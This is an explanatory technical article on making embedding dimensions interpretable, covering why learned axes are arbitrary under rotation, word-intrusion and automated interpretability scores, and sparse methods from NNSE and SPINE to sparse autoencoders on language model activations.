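# Making Embeddings Interpretable by Retraining, Rotation and Probing

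## What an embedding is and why its dimensions have no fixed meaning

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a model assigns to a word, sentence or other input so that inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines and large language models handle text in this form. Each position in the list is a dimension, or coordinate. A typical modern embedding of the word *cherry* is a few hundred decimal numbers, with nothing to indicate what any one of them means.

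Older word vectors did not have this problem. Linguists of the 1950s had noticed that words with similar meanings occur near similar words, and the simplest way to put that into numbers is to count those neighboring words. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) count how often *pie*, *data* and *computer* occur near a given word in Wikipedia. *Cherry* gets (442, 8, 2), *digital* gets (5, 1683, 1670) and *information* gets (5, 3982, 3325).

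The dot product, $v \cdot w = \sum_i v_i w_i$, compares two such vectors by multiplying them position by position and adding up the results. For *cherry* and *information* it is 40,716, which is large only because *information* is a common word with large counts. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors removes that effect and leaves the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine is 0.018 for *cherry* and *information* and 0.996 for *digital* and *information*.

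Each dimension of a count vector has a meaning because someone chose it before the counting began. A full count vector is long, with one dimension for each word in the vocabulary (often 10,000 to 50,000), and nearly all its entries are zero. Learned embeddings are short (50 to 1,000 dimensions) and dense, with few or no zeros. Jurafsky and Martin report that learned embeddings do better than count vectors in every language-processing task, but add that the dimensions of learned embeddings "don't have a clear interpretation".

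The best-known learned word vectors, word2vec, GloVe and fastText, give each word a single static vector, so *mouse* has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. BERT and later language models compute contextual vectors, so the vector for *mouse* depends on the sentence around it. A sentence or text embedding combines the vectors of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) into one, for instance by averaging them (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*). Today's strongest embedding models start from a large language model. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a recipe that removes the output layer that predicts words, pools the last layer's vectors into one, and then trains the model further so that similar texts end up close together. Users still compare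 the resulting embeddings by dot product or cosine.

### Why the axes are arbitrary

Word2vec shows most plainly where the meaning of the coordinates goes missing. Its usual variant, skip-gram with negative sampling, trains a classifier on pairs of words. In the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", *apricot* and *jam* form a real pair; *apricot* and *aardvark* form a false one, made with a randomly drawn noise word. The algorithm keeps two vectors for each word, $w$ for its role as target and $c$ for its role as context, and sets the probability that a pair is real to $\sigma(c \cdot w)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For one real neighbour and $k$ noise words, the quantity that training tries to make small is

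$$L = -\Big[\log \sigma(c_{pos} \cdot w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-c_{neg_i} \cdot w)\Big].$$

Training starts from random vectors and gradually adjusts them to lower $L$. Afterwards, most users keep only the target vectors, though some add the target and context vectors together.

No single coordinate appears in that formula by itself. Coordinates affect the loss only through dot products of a word vector with a context vector. Now stack the word vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$ and the context vectors as the rows of a matrix $C$, so that $WC^\top$ holds all these products at once. Take any invertible matrix $S$ (one whose effect another matrix can undo), replace $W$ by $WS$, and replace $C$ by $C(S^{-1})^\top$. Then

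$$WS\,\big(C(S^{-1})^\top\big)^\top = W S S^{-1} C^\top = W C^\top.$$

The products are unchanged, so the loss is too, and the new vectors fit the text exactly as well as the old ones. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, makes this argument for models such as word2vec and fastText, although his formula omits the transpose needed for row vectors. A proof in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) includes the transpose and covers any model whose likelihood depends only on the product of the two matrices. The argument also holds for GloVe and for latent semantic analysis, a 1990 method that approximates a table of counts by a product of two smaller matrices. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, treat all of these models as one case.

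After training, people compare word vectors with each other by cosine, but the loss doesn't determine those cosines. The dot products between word vectors are the entries of $WW^\top$, which becomes $WSS^\top W^\top$ when $W$ is replaced by $WS$. This change preserves the cosines only if $SS^\top$ is the identity matrix or a multiple of it. If $SS^\top = I$, then $S$ is an orthogonal transformation, which rotates or reflects the space and leaves all lengths, distances and angles unchanged. If $SS^\top$ is another multiple of the identity, $S$ also rescales the space uniformly, which doesn't affect cosines.

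A made-up example in two dimensions shows both kinds of change.

| | *cat* | *dog* | context *fur* | *cat* · *fur* | *dog* · *fur* | cosine of *cat* and *dog* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | 5 | 7 | 0.80 |
| First axis stretched threefold for words, shrunk threefold for contexts | (6, 1) | (3, 2) | (0.33, 3) | 5 | 7 | 0.91 |
| Everything rotated by 45° | (0.71, 2.12) | (−0.71, 2.12) | (−1.41, 2.83) | 5 | 7 | 0.80 |

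The training loss is the same for all these rows. Stretching increases the similarity between *cat* and *dog*. Rotation preserves their similarity but changes the first coordinate of *dog* from positive to negative, so a reader who had worked out a meaning for "dimension 1" from its high-scoring words would have to work it out again.

In 300 dimensions, $S$ has 90,000 entries to choose. Carrington and colleagues count $d(d+1)/2 - 1$ degrees of freedom that change the cosines, which is 45,149 here. One more sets the overall scale. The remaining 44,850 are rotations, which determine the basis, the set of axes in which the vectors are written. Neither the training loss nor any test based on cosines favours one basis over another.

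Carrington and colleagues worried mainly about the part of this freedom that changes cosines, because it means that one embedding may beat another on a word-similarity test merely through a lucky pick among equally good solutions. They constrain the word vectors by requiring $VV^\top = I$, where $V$ holds the word vectors as columns, so that only orthogonal transformations remain possible. Penalties on the size of the two matrices have the same effect. A few further rules about order and sign leave a single solution. This makes the axes unique, but the rules are only conventions and give no reason to expect that a person could interpret them.

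This argument applies only to vectors that reach the loss solely through dot products. Inside a neural network, a nonlinear function often acts on each coordinate separately, so the network's own axes can matter. Some embedding models are also trained with a loss that treats coordinates unequally. In Matryoshka training, for example, the first few coordinates have to work as a short embedding by themselves. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) fitted the best rotation between two such models and found that it typically matched the first 16 to 32 dimensions of one with the first 16 to 32 of the other. A coordinate's position in these models therefore gives some information about its importance, but not its topic.

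### New axes, nearly the same geometry

Word2vec begins with random vectors and draws random noise words, so two runs on the same text produce different vectors. The runs could differ by any invertible matrix without changing the loss, but in practice they tend to differ by something close to a rotation. Zobnin shows why this must happen when two runs yield nearly the same cosines, and finds that the raw axes of his retrained fastText models match poorly from one run to the next.

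Suppose two models embed the same objects in $D$ dimensions, and their dot products differ by at most $\delta$ (as a root mean square over all pairs of objects). Maystre and colleagues show that some orthogonal transformation then brings the two sets of vectors to within an average squared distance of $\sqrt{2D}\,\delta$. Finding the best such transformation is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which a standard matrix decomposition solves directly. The bound is loose. With 300 dimensions it is about $24\delta$, so for vectors of length 1, $\delta$ must be about 0.01 or less for the bound to be informative. The distances that Maystre and colleagues measured between real models were far below the bound.

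Their retrieval experiment shows how mismatched axes affect a working search system. They took seven public text-embedding models and, in every combination, used one to embed the documents and another to embed the queries. Search across models failed almost completely with the raw vectors. It became feasible after one orthogonal transformation, fitted on 10,000 documents, and on two of the three tasks a stronger query model could then substantially improve on the original pairing.

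Something similar holds for models that share no training text. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used small language models, each trained on a single language. For 36 pairs of languages, they took a sentence's vector in one model and looked for its translation among roughly a thousand sentence vectors in the other. The nearest vector was the correct translation 0.2% of the time on the raw axes and 88.7% of the time after a single orthogonal transformation. More flexible maps, which could also stretch and bend the space, were right only about 81% of the time, even though they brought the vectors closer together on average.

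Zhou and colleagues then inserted an English model's internal vector for a country into the German model while it was completing a sentence about another country's capital. When they applied the rotation, the insertion raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the vector came from the German model. Random vectors raised it in about 50% of cases. Unrotated English vectors did worse than random ones, probably because the German model's later layers processed a coherent signal on the wrong axes as a signal for something else.

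Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that rotating an image-and-text model's image and text vectors together also leaves its training loss unchanged. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA families, they found that after a shift of the average, one orthogonal map fitted only to align two models' image vectors also aligned their text vectors.

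Training a model from a new random start produces new axes, but a model that continues training from existing weights inherits its axes. Chan and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and found that the coordinates mostly stayed in place, drifting markedly only after prolonged training.

### Three ways to get readable dimensions

One can learn a lot from an embedding without reading its coordinates, for example by listing a word's nearest neighbours or doing arithmetic with vectors. Jurafsky and Martin recount that in word2vec vectors trained on news, *computer programmer* minus *man* plus *woman* lands nearest to *homemaker*. But cosine similarity measures only how close two words are, not in what respect, and the arithmetic reveals a bias only if someone already suspects it. *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*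 (Simhi and Markovitch, 2022) lists the hoped-for uses of a readable space: debugging an embedding, comparing it with alternatives, and detecting hidden bias. Opitz and colleagues add explaining to search engine users why one document came up and another did not.

Simhi and Markovitch also sort the earlier attempts into three groups.

Some researchers train new axes. When rotating an embedding doesn't change the loss, they can add a term that a rotation would change, such as one that pushes most coordinates to zero or makes a given dimension follow a given concept. Simhi and Markovitch object that this produces a new, interpretable model without explaining the original one.

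Other methods rotate the existing axes to make them easier to interpret, looking for the orthogonal transformation that best aligns the coordinates with concepts. In a 300-dimensional space, such a transformation has 44,850 free parameters, and changing them leaves all cosines the same. The new axes must also stay at right angles to each other, even though concepts need not be at right angles.

A researcher can also leave the axes alone and test what the vectors encode by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict a known property, such as part of speech, from the finished vectors. For word2vec and its relatives, the coordinates a linear probe relies on depend arbitrarily on the training run. The choice of axes doesn't affect whether the probe can recover the property, because its weights can compensate for any invertible $S$.

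*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) makes a coarser distinction, between models that are interpretable by design and post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training. Post-hoc explanations cannot harm the model's performance, but critics say they misrepresent the model. Researchers still have to verify that a model designed to be interpretable actually is.

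The three groups don't have sharp boundaries. Simhi and Markovitch list a 2015 method by Manaal Faruqui and colleagues under training or retraining, but that kind of sparse coding, which rewrites each vector so that most of its coordinates are zero, can be applied to finished vectors as well as during training. Simhi and Markovitch's own method doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups. It describes a text by the cosines between its vector and the vectors of Wikipedia category names, of which there are 37 at the coarsest level and 3,467 two levels down. This gives the text new named coordinates, whose axes are generally not at right angles, without retraining the model.

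## How the interpretability of a dimension is measured

Researchers who retrain or rotate an embedding to make its dimensions readable have to show that the new dimensions are easier to read. They usually do this with the word intrusion test. They take the five words with the highest values on one dimension and add an intruder, a word that ranks low on this dimension but high on another. People then see the six words in random order and say which one doesn't belong.

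Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, illustrate the test with *daughter*, *wife*, *sister*, *mother* and *son*, plus the intruder *bigram*. Anyone can spot *bigram*, so the other five must share a meaning. If they didn't, people could only guess, and would be right one time in six. Park and colleagues draw the intruder from the lower half of the dimension, so it is unlikely to fit with the top words. It must also be in the top 10% of another dimension, because people might reject a word just for being obscure.

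That precaution comes from Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, who devised the test for topic models. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. Most people pick *apple* out of *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, but nobody can do much with *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*. Chang and colleagues paid eight online workers to answer each question and scored a topic by the fraction who found the planted word. For $S$ judges, where judge $s$ picks word $i_s$ and the true intruder is $\omega$, this "model precision" is

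$$MP = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}(i_s = \omega).$$

One study compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The kind that generally predicted unseen text best produced the topics that people found hardest to understand, so better prediction did not mean more interpretable topics.

Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell adapted the test to word embeddings in 2012, applying it to dimensions instead of topics. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls it the "de facto" evaluation of interpretability.

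A low score can be misleading. One of Chang and colleagues' newspaper topics had the top words *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Four of these words obviously belong together, but seven of the eight judges named *taxis* as the intruder, so the topic got nearly the lowest possible score. The protocol in *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* avoids this by having judges mark every word with a minus, a plus-minus or a plus, so they can record hesitation or say that nothing fits.

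Percentages from different papers are hard to compare because the details of the test vary. *Word Equations* (2020) uses four top words and a random word from the bottom half of the dimension. The random word need not rank high in any other dimension. With five words to choose from, guessing gives 20% instead of 17%. Judges vary too. When Manaal Faruqui and colleagues gave three people the test in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), the judges agreed 57% of the time on ordinary dense vectors and 71% of the time on sparse ones. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018), Şenel, Utlu and colleagues gave five people 600 five-word questions, 300 on raw GloVe vectors and 300 on a version trained to follow a thesaurus. The judges averaged 28% on raw GloVe, not far above guessing, and 71% on the thesaurus version, where individual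 judges found between 170 and 242 of the 300 intruders.

### Scores without judges

Those 600 questions covered only two embeddings. Park and colleagues had sixteen rotated embeddings of 300 dimensions each, plus several baselines, and considered human judges impractical. They replaced them with a distance ratio, adapted from Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*. For the top $k$ words $w_1, \dots, w_k$ of a dimension and an intruder $w^*$, it is

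$$DR = \frac{D_{inter}}{D_{intra}}, \qquad D_{inter} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} dist(w_i, w^*), \qquad D_{intra} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} dist(w_i, w_j),$$

where $dist$ is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine. The numerator is the mean distance from the intruder to the top words, and the denominator is the mean distance among the top words themselves. To score a whole embedding, Park and colleagues average each of the two quantities over all dimensions before dividing. They use $k = 5$ and repeat the calculation three times for each dimension.

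The earlier made-up example had *cat* = (2, 1) and *dog* = (1, 2). If we add *tax* = (−1, 3) and set $k = 2$, *cat* and *dog* have the highest values on the first axis. *Tax* has the lowest value on that axis and the highest on the second, so it qualifies as the intruder. The distance between *cat* and *dog* is 0.20. *Tax* is 0.86 from *cat* and 0.29 from *dog*, an average of 0.58, so the ratio is 0.58/0.20 = 2.9. Real embeddings have much lower ratios. Park and colleagues got 1.26 for raw skip-gram vectors, 1.10 for raw GloVe, and 1.60 for their best rotation.

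Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, objected that such ratios come entirely from the embedding, so they may not reflect how a person would interpret the words. They instead used human judgment once, in advance, by adapting word lists made for teaching into a dataset called SEMCAT, which has 110 categories, such as cooking, geography and metals, and 6,559 different words. A dimension scores well if the words at one of its ends belong to one of these categories.

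Let $S_j$ be the set of words in category $j$, $n_j$ their number, and $V_i^+(m)$ and $V_i^-(m)$ the $m$ words with the highest and lowest values on dimension $i$. The score of dimension $i$ for category $j$ is

$$IS_{i,j} = \frac{100}{n_j}\,\max\Big(\big|S_j \cap V_i^+(\lambda n_j)\big|,\; \big|S_j \cap V_i^-(\lambda n_j)\big|\Big).$$

A dimension's score is its highest $IS_{i,j}$ over all categories, and the embedding's score is the average over its dimensions. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how far down the ranking to look. Suppose a furniture category holds only *bed*, *table*, *chair* and *sofa*, and a dimension's four highest-ranked words are *chair*, *sofa*, *river* and *table*. With $\lambda = 1$, the score is 75. With $\lambda = 2$, the top eight words count, so if *bed* is seventh the score rises to 100. Şenel and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 5$. At that setting, raw GloVe scored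 12.0 and random vectors scored 5.1.

In their 2018 work they loosened the formula to allow for small groups within a category, replacing $n_j$ with the number $n$, from a chosen minimum up to $n_j$, that gives the highest score. With a minimum of 5 and $\lambda = 5$, a dimension reaches 100 if five of its top 25 words belong to one category. The formula as printed doesn't cap the score at 100.

### Agreement with people

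In the 2018 experiment, Şenel and colleagues scored the same two embeddings both ways. The loosened SEMCAT score was 29.2 for raw GloVe and 65.2 for the thesaurus version, while people found 28% and 71% of the intruders, respectively. The scales differ, so the closeness of the numbers is a coincidence, but the thesaurus version scored much higher on both. Embeddings this far apart are an easy case, so the results can't show whether the score and the judges would agree about single dimensions or about two embeddings of similar quality.

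The evidence for the distance ratio is weaker. Park and colleagues used it in place of human judges, so their results don't show whether the two agree. Sparse vectors made by Faruqui's method also scored lower on the ratio than the dense originals (1.09 against 1.26 for skip-gram), whereas Faruqui's judges agreed with each other more often on the sparse vectors. The two groups worked with different embeddings, so their results don't clearly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason for caution.

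Some researchers give the same quiz to a language model instead of people. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), GPT-3.5 tended to pick words at certain positions in the list, whatever the words were. Each question was therefore asked five times, with the words rotated so that the intruder appeared once in each position.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) applies the idea to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's dense internal vectors as sparse ones. The judge reads five short passages instead of five words and has to find the one that doesn't belong. The researchers took a subset of the tests themselves and sorted the autoencoder's dimensions into five grades by accuracy. The language model's grades agreed significantly with theirs but underestimated how interpretable the dimensions were. Part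 of that gap may arise because the model started every question afresh, while the researchers could use what they had learned from earlier ones.

### What the scores leave out

All these tests use only the words at the ends of a dimension. Five words are 0.01% of a vocabulary of 50,000, and a dimension can also carry information about words in the middle. In Şenel and colleagues' GloVe vectors, words about cars average −0.08 on dimension 133, almost the same as the −0.04 for the whole vocabulary. But the car words have a standard deviation of only 0.15, against 0.35 for all words, so they cluster tightly near the centre. A value far from zero on this dimension is therefore evidence that a word is unrelated to cars, which a list of top words would not show.

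The result also depends on which end of a dimension the researcher reads. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* found that its dimensions usually made sense at only one end. When Park and colleagues switched from always reading the positive end to reading whichever end had the larger absolute values, the ratio for their best rotation rose from 1.60 to 2.44, with no change to the embedding.

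Sparse vectors make it easier to look beyond the words with the most extreme values on a dimension, because most words have a value of exactly zero there. In *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings*, Balogh, Berend and colleagues label each dimension with the concept most strongly associated with all its non-zero words. They take the concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts (such as that lemons are yellow) that is much larger than SEMCAT but noisier. They hold back 40% of each concept's words when choosing the labels, then check each label by counting how many of its held-back words are also non-zero on the dimension.

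Any such list includes only the categories its makers thought of. Şenel and colleagues point out that people can group *sun*, *lemon* and *honey* by colour, or *snail*, *tractor* and *tortoise* by speed. A dimension for slow things could be clear to a reader and still get a poor SEMCAT score. SEMCAT's makers also deliberately removed groups of words that share only a part of speech. Yet a linguist would immediately recognise the pattern in one of Park and colleagues' rotated dimensions, whose top words were *that*, *which*, *when*, *where* and *but*. The score also depends on the number of categories used. Raw GloVe scored 8.4 with 30 randomly chosen SEMCAT categories and 12.0 with all 110.

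The loosened formula also requires choosing a minimum group size, which affects how embeddings compare. With a minimum of 5, the thesaurus-trained embedding tied with a crude alternative that takes the dot product of each GloVe vector with the average vector of each thesaurus group. With a minimum of 10, the crude version scored higher, 54.0 to 45.9.

The distance ratio needs no categories, but its values aren't directly comparable between embeddings. For example, the threefold stretch of the first axis, which doesn't affect the training loss, moves *cat* to (6, 1), *dog* to (3, 2) and *tax* to (−3, 3). The words keep their order on each axis, so a judge would get the same quiz. But the distance between *cat* and *dog* falls to 0.09 and the average distance to *tax* rises to 1.39, so the ratio increases from 2.9 to 15.8.

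An orthogonal transformation preserves all distances, so the ratio is a reasonable way to compare an embedding with its own rotations, but a poor way to compare skip-gram with GloVe or a dense embedding with a sparse one. Measuring all distances in one separate embedding would put them on a common scale. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* takes a similar approach, using a small sentence-embedding model to check whether the passages that activate a dimension cluster together.

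### Coherence and faithfulness

Even a perfect intrusion score shows only that a dimension's top words seem related to readers, a property called coherence. Understanding a model also requires faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the original model represents or uses.

Simhi and Markovitch separate the two with a thought experiment in which an algorithm names each of an embedding's $D$ dimensions with a random English word. If dimension 57 is named *harbour*, a news story with a high value there is described as "strongly *harbour*". The description is in plain English, and a classifier trained on the renamed dimensions makes the same decisions as before because the numbers haven't changed, but the reader learns nothing about the model from the names.

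This argument undercuts a common defense of readable embeddings, that they perform as well as the originals on standard tasks. Good performance shows that the information is still in the vectors, but it doesn't show that the information has been named correctly. The standard intrusion test doesn't catch random names either, because the judges never see a name. *Word Equations* comes closer with a version of the test that also shows judges the dimension's label. The labels improved the judges' results (p = 0.040), which random words would be unlikely to do. However, this version checks a label only against the dimension's most extreme words.

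Simhi and Markovitch therefore test descriptions differently. They train a classifier on the original embedding to sort texts into two classes. A rater then sees three key phrases from the description of a text, but not the text itself, and chooses between the same two classes. They measure how often the rater agrees with the classifier, including when the classifier is wrong. For most datasets they chose ten texts that the classifier had classified correctly and ten that it had not, so a rater who always named the true class would agree with the classifier only half the time.

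Random names would fail this test, and naming each dimension after the common word with the highest value on it did little better. Simhi and Markovitch tried the second method on a sentence-embedding model, with language models as raters. Averaged over their 24 comparisons, the raters agreed with the classifier about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Coherence can improve while an embedding loses most of its structure. Şenel and colleagues replaced GloVe's dimensions with projections onto 300 randomly chosen words. The SEMCAT score rose from 29.2 to 47.6, presumably because the top words of each new dimension were neighbours of a single word. Accuracy on semantic analogies, such as finding the word that relates to *king* as *woman* does to *man*, fell from 79% to 3%. Raw GloVe coordinates, by contrast, are exactly what the model learned, but people can barely interpret them.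 Coherence and faithfulness therefore need separate tests, one of whether people can tell what a dimension's words have in common and one of whether the dimension's description lets them predict what the model will do.

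## Learning sparse embeddings

A loss that depends only on dot products has the same value after any rotation of the vectors, so it can't single out one set of axes. An L1 penalty can, because it adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, and that sum depends on the axes. For example, the made-up vector for *cat*, (2, 1), has an absolute sum of 3. If we turn the axes until the first one points straight at *cat*, the vector becomes (2.24, 0) and the sum falls to 2.24. The L1 penalty is therefore lower in the second basis, where one coordinate is zero. A penalty on length would be the same in both bases, because rotating the axes leaves the vector's length at 2.24.

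That turn also changes *dog* from (1, 2) to (1.79, 1.34) and raises its sum from 3 to 3.13. All words share the same axes, so the penalty tends to be lowest on axes where most words lie at or near zero. The differences in the sum grow with the number of dimensions. In 300 dimensions, a vector of length 1 has an absolute sum of 1 if it lies along an axis and 17.3 if all its coordinates are the same size.

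Requiring coordinates to be non-negative also limits which axes can be used. Rotating the example by 45° gives *dog* a first coordinate of −0.71, which violates this requirement.

Neither rule refers to meaning, so researchers have to test whether the axes are readable. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) base their hope for readable axes on studies in which psychologists asked people to list the properties of things. People name a few characteristic properties and leave out what is absent. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but wouldn't add that it lacks the Statue of Liberty.

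### Sparse word vectors

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell applied both rules in their 2012 method, non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE). It starts from co-occurrence statistics. If $x_i$ is the row of statistics for word $i$, the method looks for a short list of directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, and a new vector $a_i$ for each word that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(\lVert x_i - D a_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a_i \rVert_1\Big), \qquad a_i \ge 0.$$

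The first term is the error in rebuilding the word's statistics as a mixture of the directions. The second is the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept in exchange for more zeros. The length of the directions must also be limited, because otherwise halving every $a_i$ and doubling $D$ would halve the penalty without changing the error. The new vectors $a_i$ are the embedding, and the researcher chooses their number of dimensions in advance.

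NNSE has to hold the whole table of statistics in memory. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings*, avoided this by adding the ban on negative values to skip-gram, which reads its text as a stream. They used no L1 penalty. After each training step, their simplest version replaces any negative coordinate with zero:

$$x_k \leftarrow \max(0,\; x_k + \gamma g_k),$$

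where $g_k$ is the change that skip-gram calls for in coordinate $k$ and $\gamma$ is the step size. If many coordinates go negative at once, this clipping moves the word far from where the training step would have put it. A second version therefore checks how many positive coordinates a step would turn negative. If the share is 1/60 or more (5 of the 300 dimensions), it shrinks the step by 40% and tries again, down to a minimum size.

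That precaution made the dimensions much easier to interpret. In the word intrusion test with five top words, people found the intruder for 32.6% of ordinary skip-gram dimensions, 61.4% with simple clipping and 94.8% with the adjusted steps. Luo and colleagues list NNSE at 92.0%. The adjusted version also matched human ratings of word similarity better than skip-gram did, with a correlation of 0.72 against 0.67 on one set of 203 word pairs and 0.57 against 0.53 on another of 3,000. However, moving from 300 dimensions to 200 or 400 generally hurt its results more than skip-gram's, although its correlation on the larger set of word pairs rose to 0.69 with 400 dimensions.

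Both methods need the original text or its statistics. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues showed in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* that sparse embeddings can be learned from finished dense ones instead. Their objective is nearly the same as NNSE's, but $x_i$ is now a word's dense vector, and a penalty on the size of $D$ keeps the directions short. The output is overcomplete, meaning it has more dimensions than the input. The method expanded 300-dimensional GloVe and skip-gram vectors to 3,000 dimensions, more than 90% of which were zero for a typical word. Ordinary gradient descent shrinks coordinates but doesn't make them exactly zero in reasonable time, so the method keeps a running average of each coordinate's gradient and sets the coordinate to zero whenever that average is no larger than $\lambda$.

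The sparse vectors scored 4.2 points higher than the dense ones on average, across four kinds of input vectors and seven tasks, such as sentiment analysis and question classification. In a non-negative version, replacing every non-zero value with 1 raised the gain to 4.8 points, so for these tasks it mattered mostly which dimensions were non-zero for a word. In the sparse version of one of the smaller embeddings, the top words of one dimension were *fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief*, and those of another were *relationships, connections, identity, relations*. The researcher sets the number of dimensions and the strength of the penalty but can't choose the topics.

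The intrusion test with three judges used only the 25 dimensions with the greatest variance from each embedding. The paper's text describes the rise from 57% to 71% as a rise in agreement between the judges, but its table lists these figures as accuracy and shows agreement rising from 70% to 77%.

### SPINE

Subramanian and colleagues also started from finished GloVe and word2vec vectors, but trained a small neural network called an autoencoder to do the rewriting. An encoder turns a word's 300 numbers into 1,000 new ones, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original 300 from them. The encoder raises negative values to 0 and cuts values above 1 down to 1. With $z_{ih}$ for the value of word $i$ on new dimension $h$, and $V$ for the number of words, the loss is

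$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_i \lVert x_i - \tilde{x}_i \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_h \max(0,\, \rho_h - \rho^*)^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{V} \sum_i \sum_h z_{ih}(1 - z_{ih}).$$

The first term is again the reconstruction error. The second penalises any dimension whose average value over the vocabulary, $\rho_h$, exceeds a target $\rho^*$ of 0.15. A dimension could meet that target without being sparse if every word had the value 0.15. The third term discourages this, because $z(1-z)$ is zero only at 0 and 1. It adds about 0.13 per word to the loss if every word has the value 0.15, but nothing if 15% of the words have the value 1 and the rest have 0.

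Subramanian and colleagues also tried a plain L1 penalty, but making it strong enough to reach the same coherence worsened reconstruction. They point out that L1 depends only on the sum of absolute values, not on where the zeros fall. The penalty can be the same whether one dimension is zero for all words, and therefore useless, or two dimensions divide the vocabulary between them.

The intrusion test used 300 dimensions drawn at random from each embedding. Three online workers answered each question, which listed four top words from a dimension and an intruder. Faruqui's sparse coding, also with 1,000 dimensions, served as a comparison.

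| | GloVe | GloVe, sparse coding | GloVe, SPINE | word2vec | word2vec, sparse coding | word2vec, SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders found (%) | 23.0 | 28.2 | 68.4 | 26.1 | 41.8 | 74.8 |
| Question classification (% correct) | 82.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Computer newsgroups (% correct) | 71.7 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Noun-phrase bracketing (% correct) | 73.1 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
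| Word similarity (correlation × 100) | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 62.8 |

SPINE's dimensions were far easier to interpret. On the tasks, it did better than GloVe in six of seven cases but better than word2vec in only three, and sparse coding of the word2vec vectors did better than SPINE in five. Word similarity scores fell with both inputs, which makes sense because SPINE reconstructs the vectors imperfectly and isn't designed to preserve cosines.

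Faruqui's method did much worse here than in its own evaluation, but so did the raw vectors, which scored 57% with Faruqui's judges and only 23% and 26% with the online workers. Dimensions with high variance are probably easier to read than randomly chosen ones, and three judges in a laboratory may take more care than online workers. Comparisons within each experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between experiments.

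The size of the embedding affected how readable it was. SPINE's coherence deteriorated with 500 dimensions and improved with 2,000 or more, but Subramanian and colleagues report that the larger sizes severely reduced task performance. In the extreme case, where every word had its own dimension, each dimension would be perfectly clear, but the embedding would contain no information about which words are alike.

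### Sparse autoencoders for language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a language model has the same design as SPINE's network, with a different input. It receives the vector $h$ that the model computes for one token at one layer, and so it has to deal with contextual representations instead of a fixed list of words. In the basic version,

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc} h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec} z + b_{dec}, \qquad L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

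where $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Each coordinate of $z$, usually called a latent or a feature, has its own column in $W_{dec}$, a direction in the model's original space. The SAE thus describes $h$ as a sum of a few directions taken from a long list. The list is long because many researchers believe that models store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). The popular TopK version drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values of $z$, setting the others to zero.

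Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each word. A trained SAE encodes each input in one step, which makes it practical for large amounts of new text and for documents as well as words.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE in this way. They passed each document through Llama 3.3 70B and took the vectors at layer 50. An existing SAE, trained on a million chat conversations, turned each token's vector into 65,536 latents. They kept each latent's highest value across the document's tokens, which gave one sparse vector per document. To name a latent, they gave a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and the model wrote a label such as "mentions of dogs".

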